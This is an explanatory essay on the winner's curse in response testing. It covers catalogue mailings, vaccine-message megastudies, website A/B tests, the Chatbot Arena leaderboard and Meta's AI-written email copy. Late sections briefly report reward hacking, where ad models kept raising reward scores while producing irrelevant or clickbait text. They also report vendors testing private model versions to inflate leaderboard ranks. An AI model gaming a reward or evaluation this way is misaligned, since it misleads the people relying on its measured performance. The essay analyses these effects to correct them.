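If a list has a long-run response rate of 1.5%, a test of 5,000 names has a sampling error of 0.17 percentage points. If the underlying rate also moves by about 0.25 points from one mailing to the next, the total error is 0.30 points. A test of 50,000 names would cut the sampling error to 0.05 points but the total error only to 0.26. The mailer would pay for ten times as many names and learn little more, because all of them received the catalogue in the same week. Several smaller tests on different dates would be more useful.

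Rollouts tend to do worse than tests because mailers choose the lists that did well, and a list tested in a good week is more likely to be chosen. Without that selection, the extra variation between mailings wouldn't cause a shortfall, since a rollout is as likely to have a good week as a bad one. Suppose lists average a 1.5% response, and their long-run rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If a list draws 2% in a 5,000-name test, the rollout forecast is 1.88% after shrinkage for sampling error alone, and 1.75% after also accounting for the variation between mailings.

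Mailing both packages on the same day gives a test some protection against the effects of timing, because a bad week lowers the response to both and much of its effect cancels out when they are compared. The protection fails when conditions favour one package. For example, a letter about saving tax might beat the control in March but lose to it in July.

McIntyre recommends measuring this background noise with a "no-test test", in which two groups receive identical catalogues at the same time. In one test at a national cataloguer, one group significantly outperformed the other. Chance should cause such a result about one time in 20, but McIntyre says apparently significant differences turn up often. She usually suspects errors in recording the codes, or a computer operator who cut an alphabetical file in half instead of splitting it at random. Both would also distort a real test, and standard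 error formulas don't account for them.

These problems matter most when a test is meant to pick between lists. Morwitz and Schmittlein (1998), in *Testing New Direct Marketing Offerings*, note that companies sometimes use tests to decide whether to launch a product, but more often to decide which lists to rent and which customers to contact. They drew on psychological research into errors of expert judgement to examine how managers designed and interpreted tests for two new offers. They argue that combining managers' judgement with statistical models can raise profits.

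Mailers already have an informal safeguard. *How To Forecast The Rollout Response Of Mailing Lists* (1997) describes the usual procedure as trying 5,000 names, then another 10,000 if those work, then another 25,000. McIntyre gives the same advice. This procedure takes so long that the mailer may miss part of the benefit of a good list.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some people in the trade don't think the shortfall is luck. Hatch, in *Inviolable List Principles*, says that list owners frequently load tests with recent or repeat buyers, who respond better than the rest of the list. McIntyre doubts that a list manager could easily get a data-processing firm to do this. Neither offers figures. The season or less promising names further down the list could also be responsible.

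A winning package may also do worse because it wears out. Hatch (2020), in *Phone Call from a Total Stranger*, says that a second mailing of the same package to the same list within six months will bring half the response of the first. Hatch calls this guaranteed, which seems too confident for a rule of thumb, but some decline is plausible because the keenest buyers have already ordered.

The most useful check is to mail the old control to a random part of the rollout. If the names are worse or the season is poor, the control's response should fall too. If the winner was just lucky in the test, its lead over the control should shrink even when the control does as well as before. A second check is to retest the losers.

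| Cause of the shortfall | Old control mailed beside the winner | Losers tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Better names in the test | Falls too | Fall too |
| Poor season or less promising names | Falls too | Fall too |
| Wear-out | Falls if these people have seen it recently | Fall if these people have seen them recently |
| Selection of lucky results | Holds steady or rises a little | Rise on average |

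Without selection, extra variability pushes results up as often as down, so it has no separate row. With selection, it makes the winner fall further and the losers rise further. When the winner is a list, a different list that the mailer has used many times can take the place of the control.

Hatch's 2020 article describes a mailing sent without these checks. In 1992 an advertising agency mailed a million pieces for a travel club and got a response of 0.2%, after earlier mailings had drawn 0.7% to 1.5%. At Hatch's estimated cost of 50 cents a piece, the mailing lost about $400,000. The agency had switched to new outside lists, and the client had raised the membership fee from $35 to $50 without testing it against the old price. Hatch blames both decisions. The new lists can't be the whole explanation, because the client's own customer lists did just as badly. Without a price test, though,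 nobody can tell how much the increase contributed. The fall was so large that luck in the earlier results probably explains little of it.

Nearly all of the trade's evidence concerns lists, and it doesn't carry over directly to packages. A list owner can supply different names for the rollout than for the test, while the winning letter stays the same. Selection affects both, but a rule such as "2% becomes 1.75%" may also reflect several other effects that wouldn't reduce a package's lead over the control.

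### Nineteen flu messages, measured twice

Better evidence on messages comes from megastudies, large field experiments that test many messages at once on the same population. In one, 26 behavioural scientists designed 19 sets of text messages encouraging patients to get a flu vaccination at an upcoming doctor's appointment. The control group got only the usual appointment reminders. A vaccination counted as a success if it took place on the day of the appointment or in the three days before it.

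*A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages* (Patel, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two periods of one experiment. The team picked its first winning message using data from the 45,396 patients enrolled up to the end of December 2020. It then continued the experiment until March, randomly assigning another 29,415 patients to all 19 messages and the control. The losing messages were therefore measured again along with the winners, a check that McIntyre thought no cataloguer would pay for.

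The autumn winner was a pair of texts telling patients that a flu shot was "reserved for you". It raised vaccination by 4.5 percentage points in the autumn and by 1.1 points in the new year. The next table groups all 19 messages by autumn rank and averages the effects, in percentage points, that Patel and colleagues list for each.

| Rank in the autumn | Average effect, September to December | Average effect, January to March |
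|---|---|---|
| Top five messages | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle seven | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Bottom seven | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| All 19 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Between the autumn and the new year, the top five messages lost almost half of their effect, the bottom seven gained, and all three groups ended up with nearly the same effect. The correlation between the autumn and new year results for the 19 messages is almost exactly zero. The best message in the new year had an effect of 3.6 points, up from an unremarkable 2.0 in the autumn.

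Conditions had changed by the second period. Vaccination in the control group fell from 44.6% in the autumn to 7.6% in the new year, since most people who wanted a flu shot had already had one and COVID-19 vaccines were arriving. Patel and colleagues suggest that this lower baseline may explain some of the differences between the two periods, and it does make the effect sizes hard to compare. Relative to the baseline, even the winner's effect rose, from about 10% to about 14%. However, a change that affected every message in the same way would have preserved their ranking, and the ranking disappeared. The change in patients could have favoured the autumn's losers in particular, but selection is a simpler explanation.

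Chance can also account for most of the winner's original lead. Each message went to about 2,300 patients in the autumn, and the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.9 points per message. If all 19 messages had the same true effect of 2.0 points, the best measured effect would have been about 3.7 points on average. The team had already cut its estimate for the winner to 2.8 points in its first report to allow for this. Patel and colleagues couldn't rule out that all 19 messages worked equally well over the whole season, but with 19 noisy pairs of results, they could have missed modest real differences.

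Patel and colleagues still rank the autumn winner first for the full season, with an effect of 3.1 points. That figure combines the new results with the autumn results that made the message a winner, so it still includes part of the original luck.

The researchers had also thought that messages worked because of the phrase "reserved for you". *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared two almost identical messages from the same megastudy. One said the shot was "reserved for you", and the other said that shots would be available. Over the whole season, 34.6% of patients who got the "reserved" message were vaccinated, compared with 33.2% of those who got the "available" message and 31.3% of those who got neither. The 1.4-point difference between the wordings wasn't statistically significant, even with more than 3,300 patients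 for each. It came entirely from the autumn, and from January the rates were 11.2% for "reserved" and 11.3% for "available". The comparison isn't an independent retest, because these patients were part of the megastudy, but it gives little reason to credit the phrase with most of the winner's effect.

### Using the winning words again

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a larger megastudy, in which researchers tested 22 messages on nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients in the autumn of 2020. The winning message told people that a flu shot was "waiting for you". According to The Communication Initiative, it raised vaccination by 2.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.0 for all 22 messages. Duckworth and Milkman recommended the message for widespread use, but warn that the measured effect of a megastudy's winner is likely to be too high.

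The wording was soon used again. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 3.66 million customers of the pharmacy chain CVS. In November 2022, CVS sent eight versions of a COVID-19 booster reminder, all saying that a booster was "waiting for you". The plainest version raised booster uptake within 30 days by 1.0 percentage point compared with no reminder. The best version, which suggested a time and place for an appointment, raised it by 1.2 points.

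The fall from 2.9 points to 1.0 doesn't establish a winner's curse, because the two figures aren't comparable. The CVS study tested a different vaccine and counted vaccinations over 30 days instead of about three months. Only about 5% of the CVS control group got a booster, so 1.0 point is a relative increase of about 20%, twice the 9.9% of the Walmart winner. The CVS study confirms that a reminder with this wording works, but it can't show whether the wording is better than the alternatives, because every version used it.

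The three experiments do show how the winner's lead over the average message varies with the number of people per message.

| Experiment | Messages | People per message | Average effect | Best effect | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' appointments, autumn | 19 | about 2,300 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Walmart | 22 | about 30,000 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
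| CVS | 8 | 50,000 to 493,000 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

Some of this pattern comes from the messages themselves, since the CVS versions were closely related and few people in that study got a booster. But luck also affects the results less in the larger experiments. If all 22 Walmart messages had been equally good, the best would have led the average by about 0.5 points by chance, so its actual lead of 0.9 points is more than chance would usually produce. The CVS groups were large enough to show real differences among the eight versions, though the best and worst were only about a quarter of a point apart.

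Telling people that a vaccine is theirs has some independent support. Buttenheim and colleagues cite a trial from early 2021 in which Hengchen Dai and others told patients that a COVID-19 vaccine had just been made available for them and that they should claim their dose. That message increased vaccination more than a basic reminder did. So the winning idea can be good even though the megastudy overstated its effect.

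### Adding up the wins on a website

Companies that run many A/B tests often add together the measured gains of all the changes they launch, which also adds together the selection bias in each. Suppose a company tests 100 changes to a website, none of which has any effect on sales, and the standard error of each measured gain is 0.5%. Two or three will pass the usual significance threshold by luck, with an average measured gain of about 1.2% each. If the company launches these and adds up their gains, it will report an improvement of nearly 3% that doesn't exist.

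Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains that Lee and Shen estimate the expected bias in a whole group of launched changes and correct the total, but do not try to correct each change separately. Kessler adds that an uncorrected total can also distort budgets at a company that funds product teams according to their measured gains.

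A company can check the sum of its measured gains with a holdout, a random group of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the launched changes. If the individual gains add up to 10% but the other users spend only 6% more than the holdout, the sum was too high. Selection may not be the only reason. Two changes may solve the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place, or users may lose interest in a feature once it is no longer new.

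Deng and colleagues, who worked at Airbnb and Microsoft, ruled out those other explanations. They randomly split the users in each of 1,026 past experiments by one product team into two halves. They selected the 168 experiments whose first half showed an effect at the lenient 10% significance level, then measured the same effects in the second half. Both halves used the same product on the same dates, so season, novelty and a change in users couldn't cause an average difference between them.

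The selected effects were generally smaller in the second half. This isn't surprising, because about 103 of the 1,026 experiments would have passed by luck if none of the changes had worked. Effects shrank more in experiments with 20 million users or fewer. The smallest selected effects nearly vanished, while the largest hardly shrank.

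## What happens to the claimed gain when tests are repeated?

When a mailer keeps testing, each winning package becomes the control for the next test. Multiplying the winning leads to estimate how much several years of testing have raised the response rate will probably give too high a figure. Each lead comes from the test that the package won, so each is probably too high, and the product contains all of their errors. For example, if three challengers in a row each beat the control by 10% in their tests, multiplying the leads gives 33% more orders for the newest package than for the first, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33, but the true gain is probably smaller.

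### Ten rounds without progress

Suppose a mailer runs ten tests in a row. In each round, the mailer sends 10,000 pieces of the control and 10,000 of a new challenger, then keeps whichever brings more orders as the next control. All eleven packages have the same true response rate of 1%. Here is one such run, with made-up but typical numbers.

| Round | Control's orders | Challenger's orders | Decision | Total gain claimed so far |
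|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 116 | Switch | 12% |
| 2 | 98 | 89 | Keep | 12% |
| 3 | 92 | 109 | Switch | 32% |
| 4 | 103 | 96 | Keep | 32% |
| 5 | 107 | 111 | Switch | 37% |
| 6 | 92 | 78 | Keep | 37% |
| 7 | 88 | 101 | Switch | 57% |
| 8 | 110 | 106 | Keep | 57% |
| 9 | 95 | 103 | Switch | 71% |
| 10 | 99 | 84 | Keep | 71% |

The last package is exactly as good as the first, but after changing packages five times, the mailer believes that response is up by 71%.

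This run is close to the average. When the packages are equal, the challenger wins half the time, so ten rounds produce about five switches. The winner of a single test this size leads by about 11.2% on average, and five such leads multiply to 1.112⁵, or about 1.70.

Sampling errors usually cancel when a mailer adds up many results. The ten differences in the table, losses included, add up to only five orders in the challengers' favour, while the five wins alone add up to 54. Leaving out the losses prevents the cancelling, so the overstatement keeps growing as long as testing continues. After twenty rounds, the same mailer would typically claim to have nearly tripled the response.

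Bigger tests reduce this inflation but don't eliminate it. With 163,000 pieces per version, the winner of a test between two equally effective packages leads by about 3%, and the claimed gain after ten rounds is still about 15%. Mudd and colleagues acknowledge that fewer, better-designed experiments could help, but think they would slow testing too much for a company that depends on trying many ideas.

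### Two rules for switching

Real challengers differ a little from the control. Suppose their true leads average zero with a spread of 5%, so that about two thirds are within 5% of the control in either direction. The next table gives average results for ten rounds with and without these differences. Under the first rule, the mailer always keeps the package with more orders. Under the second, it switches to the challenger only if the challenger's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level.

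| Rule | Challengers' true leads | Switches | Claimed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More orders wins | All zero | 5 | 70% | 0% |
| More orders wins | Spread of 5% | 5 | 75% | 7% |
| Lead must be significant | All zero | 0.25 | 8% | 0% |
| Lead must be significant | Spread of 5% | 0.3 | 11% | 1% |

Under the first rule, the claimed gain is almost the same whether or not the packages are improving, so a mailer who claims 75% can't tell from that figure whether the true gain is 7% or nothing.

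Under the significance rule, a challenger that is no better than the control passes only one time in 40, but each one that passes adds about 33% to the claimed gain. After ten rounds, nearly four in five mailers claim no gain, and the rest claim a gain of about a third or more. The 8% in the table is the average across all mailers.

The stricter rule gives a more accurate total, but it loses most of the real gain because it rejects nearly all the small improvements. Feit and Berman's argument for small tests applies here too. A mailer can sensibly switch to a package that has a small lead, as long as nobody adds that lead to the total.

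### What mailing the control again corrects

Each new round mails the last winner, now the control, to new people, which gives a fresh estimate of how good it is. In the ten-round table, the five winners averaged 108 orders in the tests they won. In the next round, the same packages averaged 100. The mailer already has evidence that the winners were lucky, but multiplying the leads together ignores it.

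The fresh score is unbiased only if the mailer records it whether or not the control keeps its place. Averaging only the rounds in which a package stayed the control would overstate its response again, because luck probably helped it in those rounds and hurt it in the ones left out.

The control's own response over the years is an easy check on the claimed total. In the table it fell from 104 orders in the first round to 99 in the last, which is hard to reconcile with a 71% gain. Real response rates also vary with the season and the lists, so a flat trend could hide some improvement, but conditions would have to get much worse over the decade to hide a gain that large.

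A mailer could save half the cost of each test by not mailing the control again and comparing the challenger with the control's earlier score. That score is usually the one that made the package a winner, so the challenger has to beat both the package and its past luck. With equal packages, the challenger in round *r* must beat *r* earlier scores and has one chance in *r* + 1 of doing so. The expected number of switches in ten rounds is then

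1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 ≈ 2

After those ten rounds, the score to beat averages about 116 orders, although the control's true rate is still 100. A challenger with a true rate of 110 now loses about seven times in ten, but it would win about three times in four if the mailer sent it and the control on the same day.

Although this is a bad way to choose packages, it produces a smaller false claim. Each new lead is measured from the previous winner's lucky score, so the leads add up to the highest score minus the first one, about 16% on average. Mailing the control afresh corrects the starting point of each test, but it also lets the next winner's luck count as a new gain.

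### A better control leaves less to find

The 7% true gain in the earlier example depends on new challengers being, on average, as good as the control, which can't stay true as the control improves. Suppose the packages that a company's writers can produce have true response rates averaging 1.0%, with a spread of 0.1 percentage points. If the control is at 1.0%, half of new packages are better. If it has reached 1.1%, only 16% are, and at 1.2% only about 2%. The better ones also beat the control by less, so the mailer needs larger tests to find them.

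Berman and colleagues make the same point about tests against an optimised default, where they expect most challengers to have no effect. False wins then make up a growing share of all wins. Kohavi and colleagues give the formula in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. If *q* is the share of challengers that are no better than the control, then at the 5% significance level

share of wins that are false = 0.025*q* / (0.025*q* + power × (1 − *q*))

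The formula uses 0.025 because only half of the 5% false alarms favour the challenger. The next table applies it to a test with the usual 80% power and to one with 10% power. A test that mails 10,000 pieces of each version has about 10% power when the better challengers beat the control by 10%.

| Challengers that are truly better | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 10% power |
|---|---|---|
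| 1 in 3 | 6% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 37% | 83% |
| 1 in 50 | 60% | 92% |

So even if a mailer runs every test the same way, the later wins can be less trustworthy than the early ones. To keep false wins at 5% of all wins with 80% power, the mailer would need a significance level of about 1% when one challenger in ten is better than the control, and about 0.2% when one in 50 is. The formula assumes that all the other challengers are exactly equal to the control. If many of them are worse, there will be fewer false wins.

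Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, used 2,766 experiments on a commercial website-testing platform to estimate what share of significant results came from changes with no effect. The share was 18% to 25% at the 5% significance level and 28% to 37% at the 10% level. They attribute these false results mainly to the large number of changes with no effect, about 70% of those tested, and less to low power. Their estimates pool the experiments, so they don't show whether the share rises as one company's control improves.

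A single false win can be very large. In 2023, Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons on a web page raised clicks by 55%. The *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the shape had no effect, was 0.037, just under the usual limit of 0.05. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports high-powered tests of the same idea that suggest minimal or no effect. A company that had multiplied its running total by 1.55 would have overstated every later total by about half.

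### Stopping when ahead

In email and web tests, the company can also watch the responses arrive, which makes it tempting to stop early. Suppose two emails are equally good, and the company checks the result ten times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as either has a significant lead. It will declare a winner about 19% of the time, instead of the 5% it would get from a single check at the end. Half of those false wins go to the challenger, so the company should expect to switch wrongly in about one test in ten, instead of one in forty.

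Leads that reach significance early are also larger. In a test with 10,000 people per version and a 1% response rate, a lead must be about 28% to be significant at the end. Halfway through, with half the responses, it must be about 39%. A company that stops at that point because the lead is significant will record a more exaggerated gain than one that waits. A company can check as often as it likes if it makes the threshold stricter. With ten checks, a significance level of about 1% at each one keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

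The evidence is mixed on how often companies stop a test as soon as the result looks good. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 commercial experiments whose owners could check the effect and its significance every day. They found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and estimated that this raised the share of false discoveries in the affected experiments from 33% to 40%. They also estimated that a company misses out on an improvement of about 2% with each false discovery, assuming it then stops looking for something better.

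*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* reports the opposite, based on 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on an American platform. If companies stopped tests as soon as they crossed a significance threshold, their *p*-values should cluster just below it, and the researchers found essentially no sign of this. Their simulations indicate they would have detected even a modest amount. The two studies used different platforms and methods, and both may be right about their own users. Early stopping would inflate a company's results, but an outsider can't assume the company does it.

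### Twenty-seven private chatbots

AI companies face the same choice when they have several versions of a model and can release only one. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors type a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means voters prefer the higher-scoring model ten to one.

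Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They collected battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They traced 27 private versions to Meta this way in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those in a separate ranking for models that handle images. The conference version of the paper describes a provider that tested 27 private versions and published one, which took second place.

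The top of the ranking also changed hands quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model was back on top a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that one company could do this without testing several versions at once. (Many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.)

In the team's main simulation of private testing, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version. Part of that gap is a genuine improvement, because the simulated versions really differed in quality. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which conflicts with the simulation. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, where any lead is luck, the team calculated a lead of about 18 points.

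The ranking's operator, now called Arena, replied that the boost from private testing was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the main simulation mixes real differences between versions with chance. It also argues that part of a ranking's purpose is to help a company find its best model.

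The winner's curse calculation puts the gain from luck between the two figures. The 18 points come from the square root of 2 ln *k*, an approximation that is too high for 50 versions. With 3,000 votes per version, one standard error is about 6.3 points, and multiplying it by the correct factor of 2.25 gives 14 points. This advantage is small, since a model with a 14-point lead wins about 52% of the votes against its rival. With fewer votes the gain from luck would be larger, about 25 points at 1,000 votes per version.

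Real differences between the versions increase the winner's lead but reduce the bias. If the versions' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average, with about 43 points from real differences and 4 from luck. Arena is therefore right that most of a large boost would be a real difference in how well the models win votes.

But a company with one entry is still competing against the best of another company's 27, and a model that wins more votes isn't necessarily better at anything else. Meta did the equivalent of testing one mail package and rolling out another when it listed a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released publicly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the ranking operator's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised to appeal to human voters. The operator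 then added the public version to the ranking separately.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the uncertainty ranges overlap, and a 17-point gap is ordinary when each score has a margin of about 20 points. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have moved up several places by luck.

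LMArena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release. A company that wants a score listed before the public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

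Singh and colleagues had called for publishing every private score and strictly limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

The new votes are a safeguard because they come from people who played no part in choosing the winner. Their effect depends on whether the old votes stay in the score, and the policy has no rule for that. If Arena keeps 3,000 old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the inflation from luck remains. Counting only the new votes would remove the inflation that came from luck in the private tests.

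## How is AI advertising copy selected, and is its measured lead real?

A mailer has to pay a copywriter for each new package, so few challengers reach a test. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write hundreds of versions of an email in minutes, which is more than most companies can test. Companies therefore use a second model to score the versions and narrow them down to a few dozen, then run a live test to pick the winner, and luck can affect both stages.

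### From first draft to live test

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used for emails and phone notifications. (All but one of them work at Meta.) It has five steps:

1. A person writes a text, and a language model writes five versions that are meant to do better.
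2. A reward model, trained on the results of past A/B tests, ranks the five.
3. The language model gets the ranked list, lists what the higher-ranked versions have in common, and writes five more that are meant to beat the leader.
4. The reward model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer.
5. The approved versions go into a live test alongside human-written ones.

Meta runs the first four steps many times in parallel. If 40 AI versions reach the live test, each from its own run, the language model wrote at least 400 versions.

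The reward model gives each text a score *s*. The difference between two scores predicts how likely one text is to beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

A difference of 0.3 means that A should win about 57% of the time. The model is trained only on pairs of texts that ran in the same past test, because open rates in different campaigns also depend on the audience and the season. Some companies have no such tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) considers a news site that has only a record of how its headlines performed over time, and warns that trends can influence both the headlines and the clicks.

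Generating *k* texts and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-k selection. In step 4, *k* is ten. The winner's score tends to be too high for the same reason as a winning package's response rate, except that the error now comes from the reward model's judgement instead of from sampling. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

*m*ₖ × √( *V*(1 − λ) )

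where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum from the earlier table (1.54 for ten texts), *V* is the variance of the errors in the scores, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences in quality. The same assumptions give the real improvement, which is *m*ₖ × √λ times the true spread. A perfect reward model would therefore find a text 1.54 spreads better than average among ten.

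Actual reward models are much weaker. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on about seven million pairs of Facebook ads that differed only in their main text. On new pairs, it identified the ad with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, and the ad scored highest out of ten would be only about a third of a standard deviation better than average.

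The true accuracy is probably a little higher, because the click rates used as the correct answers were noisy too. Each ad had at least 2,000 views, and 2,000 views at a click rate of 3% produce about 60 clicks. With so few clicks, an ad that is truly 10% better would lose the comparison about three times in ten.

The live test in step 5 starts by sending every version to the same number of people. Meta then uses Thompson sampling, which makes each version's share of the next batch equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best one. For example, if two emails each went to 10,000 people and brought 100 and 110 orders, the second has about a 76% chance of being better, so it would get about 76% of the next batch.

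Thompson sampling loses fewer opens during a test than sending every version to the same number of people. Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 40 versions on 100,000 people, using the open rates from a real campaign. With equal shares, the average open rate across the test was lower than the best version's by 44% of the average human-written email's open rate. Thompson sampling reduced this gap to 16%. Both methods nearly always finished with a text that beat the best human-written one.

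Thompson sampling does distort the averages, however. A version with a lucky start gets more traffic, which pulls its average back toward its true response rate, while one with an unlucky start gets little more traffic, so its average stays low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that each version's average response is therefore biased downward if the test runs for a fixed length. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing versions on the first batch, in which all had equal shares of traffic. But they also use that batch to decide which version was best, so the winner's curse remains.

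### Revising a text to raise its score

Lee and colleagues checked whether the revision in step 3 improves the texts or only their scores. They trained two reward models on separate sets of past tests, used one to guide the revisions, and scored the revised texts with both. The table shows the average gain in score over the first drafts.

| Model that scored the texts | After one round of revision | After two rounds | After three rounds |
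|---|---|---|---|
| The one that guided revision | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| The independent one | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

After one round of revision, the gain measured by the independent model is at least as large as the guiding model's, equivalent to the revised text beating a first draft about 59% of the time. The second round raises the guiding model's score slightly, but the independent model's gain falls by more than a third. After the third round, that gain is less than half its size after the first. A company that relied only on the guiding model's scores would have revised twice and ended up with worse texts, so Meta revises only once. The independent model is only a stand-in for real readers, and its scores would not reveal any error that both models share.

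Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar pattern outside advertising. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the task and model.

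The loop reused the same questions in every round, so its errors could build up. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the loop chose between versions on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

Training a language model on past winners can also teach it a few crude tricks. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard training on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Jiang and colleagues found that training their model for too long made its ads irrelevant or repetitive even though the reward model's scores kept rising, a problem called reward hacking. They stopped training earlier, using a second reward model and human raters to decide when.

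### Forty AI emails against ten human ones

In the largest live test that Lee and colleagues describe, Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. People wrote 10 of the versions and the system produced the other 40. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six versions were all AI.

Two smaller tests gave similar results. In a phone notification campaign with 2.7 million recipients, the best of 10 AI versions beat the best of 3 human ones by 46.7%. In a second email campaign with 2.1 million recipients, the best of 25 AI versions beat the best of 7 human ones by 36.2%.

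Choosing by the reward model's score alone would have selected a poor email. The version it scored highest in the main test finished 43rd of 50, below the average human email, and the winner ranked 19th by its score. Only six AI versions beat the best human email, and none was in the reward model's top ten.

Lee and colleagues argue that the reward model is still useful for deciding what to test, because five of the six were in its top 30. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of the list of 50 would put at least five of the six in the top 30 about one time in five. However, every AI version in the test had already come top of its own run, so the reward model may have removed worse texts earlier. The test included no AI versions chosen without the reward model, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

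### How much of the 45.1% could be luck?

The size of the selection bias depends on the open rate and the number of people in the first batch, and the paper gives neither. If the three batches were equal in size, the first had 1.7 million people, or 34,000 per version. If the best human email had an open rate of 20%, the winning AI email would have had a measured rate of 29%, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points.

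The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the 40 errors, whatever the true differences between the versions. That largest error averages 2.16 standard errors, so the bias is at most 2.16 × 0.25, or about half a percentage point. Subtracting this from 29% reduces the AI email's lead from 45% to 42%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a similar limit on the average gap between the highest measured score and the best true one.

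The next table shows the same correction for all three tests at three possible response rates for the best human version. The calculations assume that each test had three equal batches.

| Test | People per version in the first batch | Reported lead | Corrected lead at 20% | Corrected lead at 5% | Corrected lead at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main email | 34,000 | 45.1% | 42% | 39% | 31% |
| Phone notification | 69,000 | 46.7% | 45% | 44% | 40% |
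| Second email | 22,000 | 36.2% | 33% | 30% | 21% |

At a 1% open rate, the bias could account for about a tenth of the measured open rate of the main email's winning AI version, or nearly a third of its lead. The correction is deliberately harsh on the AI version, because it subtracts the largest possible average bias from that version and nothing from the best human version, which was also chosen for its high result. But the bias would be larger if the first batch was smaller. With only 500,000 people in that batch, the main email's corrected lead would be 40% at a 20% open rate and 19% at a 1% open rate.

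The paper's simulation suggests that the open rate was well above 1%. In it, a test on about 10,000 people was usually enough to find a version that beat the best human-written one. An equal split would give each of the 40 versions about 250 people. At a 1% open rate, each version would get only two or three opens, far too few to tell them apart.

The human emails also performed similarly to one another. The losses that Lee and colleagues report for the simulation imply that the best human version was only about 2% above the human average. If ten equally good emails each went to 34,000 people, the best would be about 1.7% above average by chance at a 20% open rate, and about 8% above at a 1% rate. The 2% gap fits the higher open rate much better.

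So selection within the main test probably explains no more than a few points of the 45.1%. Selection among campaigns is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues describe three campaigns that have used the system. If Meta ran others and these three had the largest leads, the reported leads would overstate what to expect from the next campaign, however large each test was.

### The advantage of having more tries

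The AI side had 40 tries at finding a good email and the human side had ten. Even without measurement error, the best of 40 would usually beat the best of ten. This advantage is real, because the company can send the better email to everyone. But it comes from the number of versions, and doesn't show that a language model writes better than a person.

If AI and human emails came from the same bell curve of quality, the best of 40 AI emails would beat the best of ten human emails by an average of about 0.62 standard deviations of true quality (2.16 − 1.54). The best human email was only about 2% above the human average, which suggests a standard deviation of little more than 1%. Another 30 emails like the human ones would therefore probably have raised the best human result by less than 1%. The AI emails must have been far more varied, and a few were much better.

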